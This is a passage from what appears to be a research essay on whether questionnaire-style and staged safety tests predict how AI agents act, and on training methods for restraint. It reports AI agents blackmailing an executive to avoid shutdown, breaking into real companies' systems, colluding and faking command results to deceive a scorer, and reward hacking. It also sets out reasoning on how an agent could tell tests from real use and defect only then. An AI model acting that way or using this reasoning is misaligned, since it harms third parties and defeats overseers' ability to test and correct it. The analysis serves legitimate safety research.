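Developers could ask the server agent in advance what it would do with an unmonitored administrator account. It would very likely say it would report the account and leave it alone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such an answer is poor evidence of what the agent would do. Many safety tests similarly describe a situation in a few sentences, offer a choice of actions and treat the model's choice as a sign of how it behaves.

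They describe four differences between a model that answers a question and the same model acting as an agent, with software around it that supplies inputs and carries out commands:

- An agent receives long, messy inputs in which nobody has picked out the morally relevant facts.
- It puts together its own sequence of commands instead of choosing from a list, and each command may look harmless by itself.
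- It acts over many steps and adjusts to the results.
- The surrounding software gives it memory and prompts it to plan, which changes how the underlying model processes the situation.

The main example is a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model is told that it could secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced, and asked whether it would. The agent version contains a chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's update and a folder of deployment files, none of which mentions copying.

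The example is a convincing argument against questionnaires but a weak illustration of a missing response. The question states everything that an agent would have to piece together, so a model that behaved differently in the two versions might have failed to notice the opportunity in the second. A developer who found such a difference would still need to find out whether the model missed the opportunity or recognized it and lacked the trained response.

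Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite a scaffold (their word for the software around a model) that raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that a scaffold can change what a model is able to do, but not that it weakens the model's restraint. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and leave open whether a model's answers carry over to its actions.

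The most relevant studies keep the harmful request the same in chat and agent settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whom Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, found that models usually refuse to perform harmful actions in chat but often perform the same actions as agents. Kumar and colleagues reported something similar for agents that use a web browser. It is fairly likely that the models recognize the harm in these cases, because the request states it openly and they show in chat that they can judge it. The probe results in *Says Block, Still Acts* also support this, since information about whether a request was safe was still present when models chose an action. But the tools and instructions around the request could lead an agent to represent it differently, for instance as a routine step in an approved job.

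In other cases, the misbehaviour itself is evidence of recognition. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that in a study by Lynch and colleagues, agents from all leading providers resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96% of cases. An agent can hardly blackmail someone without recognising that it has damaging information the person would want kept secret. The agents must therefore have understood how to use that information, but they may not have represented the blackmail as something their developers had forbidden.

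In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the closest parallel in training. They studied a model that became misaligned through reward hacking in production training, where it learned to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in how its tasks were scored. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, standard training on human feedback then made the model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Anthropic later repaired its agentic behaviour too, using different training.

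The linear readout suggests a simple explanation. If reward hacking gave bad weights to features that are active only during agentic work, training on chat would leave those weights unchanged. The model would behave well in every chat test and badly as an agent, even if it judged both kinds of situation correctly.

That explanation assumes that the model recognized its misconduct during the agentic tasks. This is plausible, because the model must have had the relevant concepts to behave well in chat, but they may not have been active while it worked on the tasks. The model's history also differs from the server agent's. Reward hacking had trained a bad response into the model, and the chat training failed to remove it. Nobody has trained the server agent to take control of anything, so if chat training didn't affect its agentic work, it would be left with whatever tendency it had from pretraining.

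Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think this is a general weakness of current training, most of which compares two short answers to a short prompt. Developers can train models as agents instead, but customers will run the models inside software (scaffolds) that the developers have never seen, and training with one scaffold may not prepare a model for another.

### Identical questions under different labels

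If a new task were the same as the old one, there would be no doubt about whether the model recognized it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) created such a case with a small model, Gemma 3 1B, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions, then fine-tuned the model on 1,500 transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer starts with the character's name, which identifies the character the model is using. After fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

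The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. It learned to answer as Alice nearly every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training on B had the opposite effect. Before the experiment, the model got 65.1% of the questions right, so it had kept most of its ability but did not use it under the other label.

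The explanation is that reinforcement learning chose between complete packages of behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of policies $\pi_i$, each of which specifies what to answer, $y$, to every prompt $x$:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

In their idealized version, the policies stay fixed and training changes only the weights $w_i$, which add up to 1. They prove that the weights of all policies with less than the highest training reward shrink towards zero. They also prove that among policies that tie for the highest reward, the one that starts ahead increases its lead. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest reward $r^*$, and the mixture currently earns $\bar r$ on average, then

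$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)\,(r^* - \bar r)$$

which is positive as long as $i$ is ahead and some worse policy still lowers the average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the server agent starts post-training as a mixture of three policies, with a weight of 30% on never taking control, 40% on taking it only when no one can tell, and 30% on taking it whenever possible. In training, someone can always tell, so the first two policies earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. By the time the third policy has fallen to 1%, the first is at about 28% and the second has grown to about 71%, even though both earned the same reward. Training has therefore strengthened the initial preference for the second policy over the first, whereas in the linear readout a preference between two such rules only survived training.

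The model clearly understood the questions labelled B. The experiment's weakness is that Barzdukas and colleagues created the failure themselves, by teaching the model a character that refuses under one label. They say their examples are small and synthetic and may not resemble natural failures. They got the same pattern with larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and with two different sets of questions instead of labels. It also appeared when the policies differed in the language they reasoned in, English or Chinese, instead of in a stated name. But they made these changes one at a time and found it hard to combine them all.

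The result therefore proves that training can succeed completely on one set of tasks and remove good behaviour on another that the model understands equally well. It doesn't show how often ordinary models contain policies that would allow this. The persona selection model gives some reason to think they might, since pretraining already supplies characters who are careful only while supervised.

More varied training does not always teach a general response. In a larger version of the experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used six labels and twenty policies, each of which answered questions under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under exactly those labels. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% on the trained labels and fell to zero on B, C and E. In CoinRun, a little variety taught the agent to go for the coin in general, but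 here it only helped identify the policy that matched the training set, because no policy in the mixture answered under every label.

They also tested whether a developer could keep up by retraining on recent tasks. The labels were now years, and each of three policies answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused all later ones. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. After training on questions from 2025, it mostly followed the 2025 policy, and after training on 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Each round fixed the year it covered, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. If the server agent's restraint depended on the date in this way, its developers could correct every failure they found and still see it fail on the next new case.

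## Does behaviour change when a model takes the situation to be real?

Barzdukas and colleagues' model answered or refused the same question depending on the label in front of it. A model's impression that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, could have the same effect as the label.

### The indistinguishability argument

Evaluation awareness wouldn't matter if the model couldn't tell a test from the real thing. After training, the weights stay fixed, so what the model does depends only on its input. Write $r(x)$ for the model's representation of a situation $x$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that it takes action $a$. The readout $g$ receives only the representation, so

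$$\pi(a \mid x) = g_a\bigl(r(x)\bigr), \qquad r(x_{\text{real}}) = r(x_{\text{test}}) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid x_{\text{real}}) = \pi(a \mid x_{\text{test}})$$

Suppose that the server agent represents a test account and the real account in exactly the same way. Then it is equally likely to leave either one alone. Even an agent that badly wanted the servers couldn't save its attempt for the real account, because it couldn't tell the two apart. To respond differently, the agent has to represent some difference between them. A log that is messier than the logs in tests could be enough, even if the agent never has the thought "this is real".

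The argument is sound, but it gives developers less assurance than it seems to. An agent that is equally likely to fail in tests and in real use can still pass every test and fail later, because real use gives it many more chances. If an agent takes such an account once in 10,000 occasions, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. At the same rate, the agent would take the account about 100 times in a million real occasions.

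Nearly equal representations don't guarantee the same behaviour either. Suppose a feature for "staged" has a weight of −20 on taking the account, and the feature is only 0.1 lower on the real servers. The score for taking it rises by 2, which is enough to turn a −1 (leave it) into a +1 (take it). An agent on a long job also gets more evidence from each command, and a simulated company has only the detail its builders gave it, so two situations that look identical at the first command may look different by the fiftieth.

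Whatever a model does in a test, it will also do in a real situation that it can't tell apart from a test. An agent that breaks into simulated servers as an exercise will break into real ones if it thinks they are simulated.

Most models will be unsure rather than certain. Consider an agent that holds back only because it fears detection. It gains $G$ from taking the account if the situation is real and loses $C$ if it is a test, and it gives probability $p$ to the situation being real. Taking the account pays if

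$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{G}$$

If the agent expects 999 tests for every real opportunity and can't tell them apart, the gain has to be more than 999 times the loss. But if it notices a detail that is 1,000 times as common on real servers as in tests, the odds rise to about even, and the gain only has to match the loss. Running many tests therefore protects a developer only while the model lacks good evidence of which situation it is in. If an agent doesn't want control, $G$ is zero or negative, and the agent leaves the account alone at any value of $p$.

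A model needs concepts like audit, sandbox, planted evidence and placeholder name to tell a test from reality, and it learns all of these in pretraining. So the server agent may understand both what the account would give it and whether the account looks planted, while an agent facing the AI-devised contract system probably understands neither. Familiar concepts can therefore help trained restraint carry over to new situations, but they can also weaken it. If training tied the restraint to signs of a test, the model loses that restraint when it recognizes that the opportunity is real.

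### When Claude Opus 4 called a scenario real

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the source of the blackmail figures that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, includes an experiment on this question. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email agent at a fictional company that could send messages without approval. The emails reveal an executive's affair and his plan to replace the model that day, much as in the scenario that Gurnee and colleagues examined. The researchers ruled out the honest options, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached.

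Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when threatened only with replacement. That rose to 96% when its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction. In control runs with neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical before they attempted it. Instructing Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its rate from 96% to 37%.

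Anthropic then added a notice to the replacement scenario. It told the model that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and should work out which before going on. Opus 4's behaviour over 500 runs depended strongly on its answer (the counts here follow from Anthropic's percentages):

| What the model concluded | Runs | Runs with blackmail | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is in a real deployment | 107 | 59 | 55.1% |
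| It is in an evaluation | 324 | 21 | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 69 | not given | not given |

The model was over eight times as likely to blackmail when it had said the situation was real. We would expect this if its restraint depended partly on signs that it was being tested.

The conclusion itself may not have caused all of the difference. All 500 runs began with the same prompt and differed only in the text the model generated, but that text included more than the conclusion. When the model wrote at length about the approaching shutdown, it may have been more likely both to call the situation real and to resort to blackmail. Researchers could isolate the conclusion's effect by writing it for the model and letting the model continue from there. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its actions, so a written statement that the situation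 is real is weak evidence that the model represented it as real.

The notice also greatly reduced blackmail overall. Even if all 69 runs without a conclusion had ended in blackmail, the total would be 149 of 500, or about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. Anthropic suggests that a model may assume its situation is real if nobody asks. That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain everything, because the 55.1% rate in runs that answered "real" is still well below 86%. Perhaps the question left some doubt even in those runs. Either way, having the concept of a test made little difference until something in the prompt activated it.

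None of these runs involved a real situation, and the scenario is so contrived that it's hard to say what real situation it represents. Opus 4 called it an evaluation in nearly two thirds of runs. When Anthropic published the study, it had seen no comparable behaviour in actual use. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on what it concludes about its situation than evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone.

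### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a perfect score could come from good values or from detecting the test. Both may apply to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never attempted blackmail but also represented the scenario as staged. A developer who looked only at the behaviour would see a large improvement over Opus 4, but couldn't tell how much of it would remain in a scenario the model took for real.

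Searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" detects awareness only when the model writes it down. In later audits using simulated deployments, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in some runs and chose its main case studies from runs in which the model never mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic says this selection is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

A more direct method is to edit the model's activations as it runs, removing the direction that separates staged from ordinary situations, and compare the rate of misbehaviour with and without the edit. If the rate goes up, the restraint depended on that direction. If it doesn't, the model may really be restrained, or it may represent the test in another way that the researchers missed.

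A rise in misbehaviour after researchers remove the direction for "staged" could have more than one explanation. Removing any large component of a model's activity can damage its behaviour, so the comparison needs a control in which researchers remove an unrelated direction of the same size. The direction for "staged" may also overlap with one for "fictional" or "harmless". Without the "staged" direction, the model might misbehave more because it no longer expects anyone to grade it, or behave better because it now takes the harm to be real.

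### Graded or harmless

A model that thinks it is being tested may conclude both that someone will judge what it does, which is a reason to behave well, and that nobody can get hurt, which is a reason to be less careful. Taking the situation to be real reverses both conclusions, so the overall effect on behaviour depends on which one mattered more to the model.

In the blackmail scenario, the expectation of being judged seems to have mattered more, since Opus 4 behaved worse when it said the situation was real. Another Anthropic scenario, which the researchers themselves call extremely contrived, is harder to interpret. The model could cancel an emergency alert and so let the executive die in a server room, and Opus 4 cancelled it in 65% of runs. It may have believed the executive would die and cancelled the alert anyway, or it may have treated the scenario as fiction in which nobody would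 really die.

In security exercises the second conclusion matters much more, because the exercise permits the attack. Breaking into a machine is the assigned task if the machine is part of the exercise, but a crime if it belongs to a stranger. A model with good values should therefore attack in the simulation and stop as soon as it learns that the target is real. The server agent could also act either way if it thinks it is being tested. It will probably leave the account alone if it thinks someone planted the account to check on it, but it may use the account if it thinks this is a hacking exercise.

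### Claude models that reached real companies

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had accidentally gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during security exercises. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the models' task was to find a piece of secret information on another machine, within a fictional scenario. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the instructions described the environment as simulated and without internet access. That was false because the outside companies that provided the environments had misconfigured them.

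Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Willison (2026) quotes its count of six runs, four of which affected the same organization. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often a model would break into a real system if it could, because the review included runs in which the model never encountered anyone else's system.

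At the start, the models had good reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, so they did to real companies what they would have done to simulated ones. This is a harmful case of what the indistinguishability argument describes. Their restraint didn't fail, because they had no reason to hold back in a simulation. That part of the record is evidence about careless test environments, but very weak evidence about what a model does with a real opportunity that it recognizes as real.

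The later part is more informative because evidence began to appear that the targets were real. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of production data and continued after recognizing that the system was real. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that each of the three models behaved differently once such evidence emerged. This doesn't show what Mythos 5 believed when it published the package, so its case is best left out of the comparison.

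Opus 4.7 and the research model came from the same developer. Each was working on a security exercise and apparently recognized that the system in front of it was real, but one continued and the other stopped. If the press accounts are right, some other difference between the models or their situations explains why they acted differently.

We can't say what it was from so few runs. The two models had different training, and they met different evidence at different points in their work. Recognition can also come in degrees. Opus 4.7 may have written that a system looked real while still giving considerable weight to its instructions, which said that everything was simulated. A model in that position has to decide whether to trust its operator's description or its own observations, and its training may never have included a case in which the description was false. Opus 4.7 would then resemble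 the server agent, except that it also had a trained response pulling the other way, since its task was to break in.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, the flag, from a target program by exploiting one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

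The best evidence about what the agents believed comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

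In an early press account, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and cited a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent was mapping out what it could do rather than trying to break things. But Hugging Face had reconstructed the intrusion from its own side, without seeing the agents' reasoning. METR later analysed that reasoning, which suggests that the agents did know what they were doing. The agents could believe at the same time that they were in a test, that Hugging Face was real, and that they had no permission to attack it, so it helps to consider each belief separately.

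The agents knew they were in a test. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute their flags, and they could have submitted them and passed, but they spent days looking for ways around the scorer they expected. They acted on what they believed about their situation rather than on the actual situation, as the indistinguishability argument assumes.

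Knowing about the test seems to have made Opus 4 behave better, but it didn't have that effect on the agents METR studied. They had a reason to cheat because they expected to be judged, and a reason to hide the cheating because they expected a check. METR found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, and all of these fakes were small experiments. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and only rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

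They also knew that nobody had authorized the attack. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. It checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, but it gives similar examples from several parts of its investigation.

It is less certain whether the agents took Hugging Face for a real company, because METR's seven questions were about their reasoning and concealment and didn't cover this directly. Several passages are hard to explain unless they did. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, worried that contacting a "real researcher" might count as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and asked the others for their consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would reach outside the sandbox. A third found a key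 that could restart or delete running Hugging Face machines, and decided for ethical reasons not to do either.

Some agents thought that Hugging Face might host their test targets or part of the scorer, and METR couldn't determine why. But an agent could believe the company was connected to the test in this way and still know that it was real. The most likely interpretation is that most of the agents knew they were attacking a real organization without permission.

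The agents' reasoning is, in one respect, unusually good evidence of what they believed. They put a lot of effort into faking the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't see it. So they had little reason to write it for an audience. But there was far too much text for people to read, and METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. METR noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so its summaries may make them look better than they were.

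### Restraint that held in places

When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack. One agent that continued gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it." Another that declined to take part called a different agent's actions malicious. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none of those agents did.

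The agents held back from deceiving a particular person and from destroying machines, but not from using stolen credentials or copying private data. This pattern is roughly what the linear readout would predict if training had attached strong negative weights to some harmful acts and weak ones to others. It also fits what Zhao and colleagues found in Qwen2, where different kinds of harm had rather different internal directions. However, a few vetoes among hundreds of agents are weak evidence for such a pattern, and OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the evaluation.

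All of these were small unauthorized acts, and none was a seizure of power. OpenAI's agents came closest, gaining administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's systems before the company shut them out within days. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classified as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An interest in acquiring access for later use can evidently arise from an ordinary task, without any wish for lasting control.

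### Training had already rewarded something similar

The attack may not have been an untrained response. OpenAI never trained its models to break into Hugging Face, but its own investigation found cases where training had rewarded much the same behaviour on a smaller scale. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it, and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine, changed the time, and was also rewarded.

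OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI thinks this communication grew out of legitimate training in which models learned to work together through an official tool. It also trained the main model to be unusually persistent. The chance that an agent joined the message board could rise with the difficulty of its task and the length of its reasoning.

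So the attack is better described as a trained response that spread beyond the sandboxes where the agents learned it. There, they had learned to look for another way through the surrounding infrastructure when a task was blocked. When the infrastructure turned out to include a real company, they mostly did the same thing. Recognizing that the company was out of bounds had little effect on the outcome, perhaps because training had so often rewarded going out of bounds.

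This makes the incident weak evidence about the server agent, as long as nobody has rewarded that agent for anything similar. But developers can't easily be sure of that. OpenAI found these rewards by searching through millions of runs after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A developer may believe that a model has no trained response to an unguarded account when the model has learned one from a broken exercise that nobody noticed.

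OpenAI has since built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI gives customers reduced this tendency by a factor of more than 100. Because the weights did not change, this suggests that the models already had a tendency towards restraint that the bare evaluation setup did not activate. But this result also comes from a test, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain in a situation that the model took to be real.

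## Can a response to real opportunities be trained without one?

Developers can't safely train the server agent on real unguarded accounts, so they have to use safe scenarios, descriptions or stories instead. A good description can remove novelty of representation. For example, a document that explains the AI-devised contract system gives the agent the concepts it was missing. But the agent already understands the unguarded account, so in that case a substitute helps only if the response the agent learns from it carries over to real accounts.

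### Staged opportunities

The most direct substitute for a real opportunity is a fake one, which Carlsmith calls a "fake rogue option". Developers get a model to believe that it could seize power when it couldn't, and see what it does. Carlsmith discusses these fakes mainly as a way to catch a model that is waiting for its chance, but developers could also train on them. If the model always believed the fakes, a real opportunity would seem almost the same to it as the ones in training. Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on this, because a model smarter than the people who build the fakes will probably recognize them and save its attempt for a real opportunity.

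Training on a fake that the model half recognizes can still help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the readout has a weight of 1.5 on "chance to take control" and a weight of 0 on "staged". The developer trains the agent on fake accounts until its score on them is −1. If $q$ is how active "staged" was on the fakes, and it is inactive on the real account, the score on the real account ends at

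$$s_{\text{real}} = 1.5 - \frac{2.5}{1+q^2}$$

If the agent never suspected anything, $q$ is 0 and the real account also scores −1. If "staged" was fully active, $q$ is 1, the two weights share the correction equally, and the real account scores 0.25, so the agent takes it. The score crosses 0 when $q$ is about 0.8. The fakes don't have to be perfect in this example, but the training becomes less effective as the agent gets better at spotting them.

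Some opportunities are also much harder to fake than to recognize. Carlsmith's example is RSA-2048, a published number with two secret prime factors that nobody has found. A model could decide to behave well until someone shows it the factors. It could check them with a single multiplication, but developers would have to factor the number themselves to fake the opportunity. An opportunity that depends on some future technology might be similar, because a convincing fake would need details that only people with the technology could supply. Developers would face this problem even if they were as intelligent as the model.

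Waiting has disadvantages for the model, though. By the time the technology exists, the model's developers may have it too and still be running tests, or safety research may have advanced so far that the model has missed its chance. The server agent's account is easy to fake, since anyone who can set up a server can plant an old administrator account on it, so the problem mostly concerns more dramatic opportunities.

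Developers could measure how convincing their fake opportunities are. Carlsmith suggests showing a model a button that would supposedly let it take over the world and asking whether the button is real, without letting the model press it. Developers would still have to guess how the model would judge a real opportunity, since they can't include one in the measurement. Carlsmith also mentions directly editing the model's internal picture of the world, which would be like inducing a hallucination, but nobody can yet do this reliably.

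Training a model until it stops taking fake opportunities to seize power may only teach it to hide its intentions. Carlsmith thinks it's much safer to use the fakes only as a test, and to change some other part of the training when a model fails. He has no precise account of why, but a plausible reason is that a small change to a scheming model's weights is more likely to conceal the scheming than to remove it.

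### Reasons as well as actions

Anthropic has tried training on near copies of a test, and it worked surprisingly badly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the behaviour seen in the agentic misalignment scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an executive. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether it was a side effect of capabilities training, or whether the safety training had a gap, and they now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's training on good conduct was chat without tools, so as an email agent the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories.

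The email agent would then be in a familiar situation without a trained response to it. This also supports Riché's conjecture that models return to pretrained tendencies in such cases. As evidence, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a random name instead of "Claude". The safety training had apparently tied good conduct partly to the name.

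They then had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 answers, all of which declined the unethical option. Average misalignment across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next they generated new answers under a system prompt that encouraged openness and respect for rules, and deleted the prompt before training. The AI still declined every time, but now it explained why. In one answer from the original set, the AI notes that staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival system, and plans its work without discussing whether that would be wrong. In one from the new set, it argues that changing the performance data would be falsification and decides to object openly to the unfair comparison. Training on the best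 of these sets reduced misalignment to about 3%. (The models' private reasoning was off, so all of this was in the visible answer.)

One explanation is that a training update changes only the weights of active features. An answer that ignores the unethical option may leave the features that represent it nearly inactive, as in the repair exercise. Writing out why the option is wrong activates those features, so the update can train a response to them.

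The most encouraging result came from training data that looked much less like the test. In the "difficult advice" dataset, a user asks the model what to do when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near copies of the test.

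| Data added to Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misalignment afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, AI declines and explains why | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on near copies. Its success depended on the last step of making the dataset, not just on the choice of topic. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Without this step, misalignment was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

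In the test, the model had tools, faced replacement and had to act for itself, none of which happened in the advice data. The data did include the idea that someone could get around oversight for a good cause, paired with a careful response. To recognize its own opportunity, a model also has to recognize that it is the one who could do this, and no example covered that. The response seems to have carried over anyway, which supports the view that training can attach a response to a general concept.

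Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues find that in situations far from that training, it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were trained with the newer methods. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Kutasov and colleagues also ran experiments in which training on near copies improved the test score but not held-out audit measures, so it mostly made the test less useful for finding misalignment.

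All of these scenarios are staged, and they make the ethical conflict vivid. An AI that is about to lose its job and holds a compromising secret is very likely to notice that it faces a moral question. The server agent, however, only finds an account that would speed up its work, so it may never start the kind of reasoning that the advice data taught. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out scenarios in which even Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, would take catastrophic action on its own.

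### Describing the response

Developers can also tell a model how it behaves without showing it any examples. Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it further on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations with users. They described the AI's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

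In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But after this kind of training, models still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A model can evidently learn from documents what the character is like without fully adopting it.

Descriptions can also determine what a model learns from examples that fit several rules. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained such preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took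 more pro-American positions on politics.

Li and colleagues call the method model spec midtraining, after the specifications in which developers describe how a model should behave. They also applied it to the agentic misalignment scenarios, using short conversations for the fine-tuning:

| Model | Misalignment before | Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
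| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning came close to this alone. However, the documents discussed self-preservation and the urge to protect one's goals, the same motives that the scenarios test. This made the scenarios much less novel, even though the documents described these motives without giving examples. With enough fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B also reached nearly zero without the documents, as long as the answers included reasoning.

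Li and colleagues also compared specifications that differed in content. When a specification only stated rules, the models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action, which Qwen2.5-32B did in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%. This matters for the server agent because no rulebook will list every kind of account it might find.

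An earlier experiment, in *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023), found a much weaker effect. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on conversations in which the assistant gives advice about broken objects but refuses to give medical advice about any body part. They left some body parts out of the conversations and added plain statements that the assistant does answer questions about those, contradicting the pattern in the examples. Over 20 runs, the statements raised the log odds of answering by 0.58 on average. That raises a probability of 1% to a little under 2%, although Meinke and Evans put it at 3%. In a related task, models with 175 billion parameters showed only a somewhat larger effect than models with 330 million.

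The two studies are fairly consistent. In the cheese experiment, the examples fit more than one rule, and the documents only had to indicate which one applied. In the medical experiment, the statements had to override the most natural reading of the examples. Li and colleagues also used far more text. Descriptions probably work best where examples leave the response open, as they do for the server agent.

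But harmful descriptions can fill the same gap. Meinke and Evans imagine a model whose pretraining data included a prediction that advanced AIs would stage a coup in 2028. Its fine-tuning examples show it behaving well on dates up to 2023. If someone runs it in 2028, it might keep behaving well, or it might attempt a coup as predicted. Nothing in the fine-tuning contradicts the prediction, and the model might not write down any reasoning for its overseers to check.

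OpenAI, by contrast, got no lasting benefits from training on documents about well-behaved AI, perhaps because of differences in method. It used more text than Li and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, but followed it with training on mathematics and coding and deliberately left out safety training. If documents mostly help a model interpret later examples of good conduct, they would have had little effect here, because the later training included no such examples. The documents were also stories and articles about AIs choosing between a good and a bad action rather than explanations of principles. OpenAI adds that such training could make a model better at recognizing evaluations without making it better behaved, and this could also explain some of Anthropic's improvements.

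### More varied training

Herd's remedy for the distance between chat and running the world is to put more of the frightening decisions into training. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, he suggests generating scenarios such as these:

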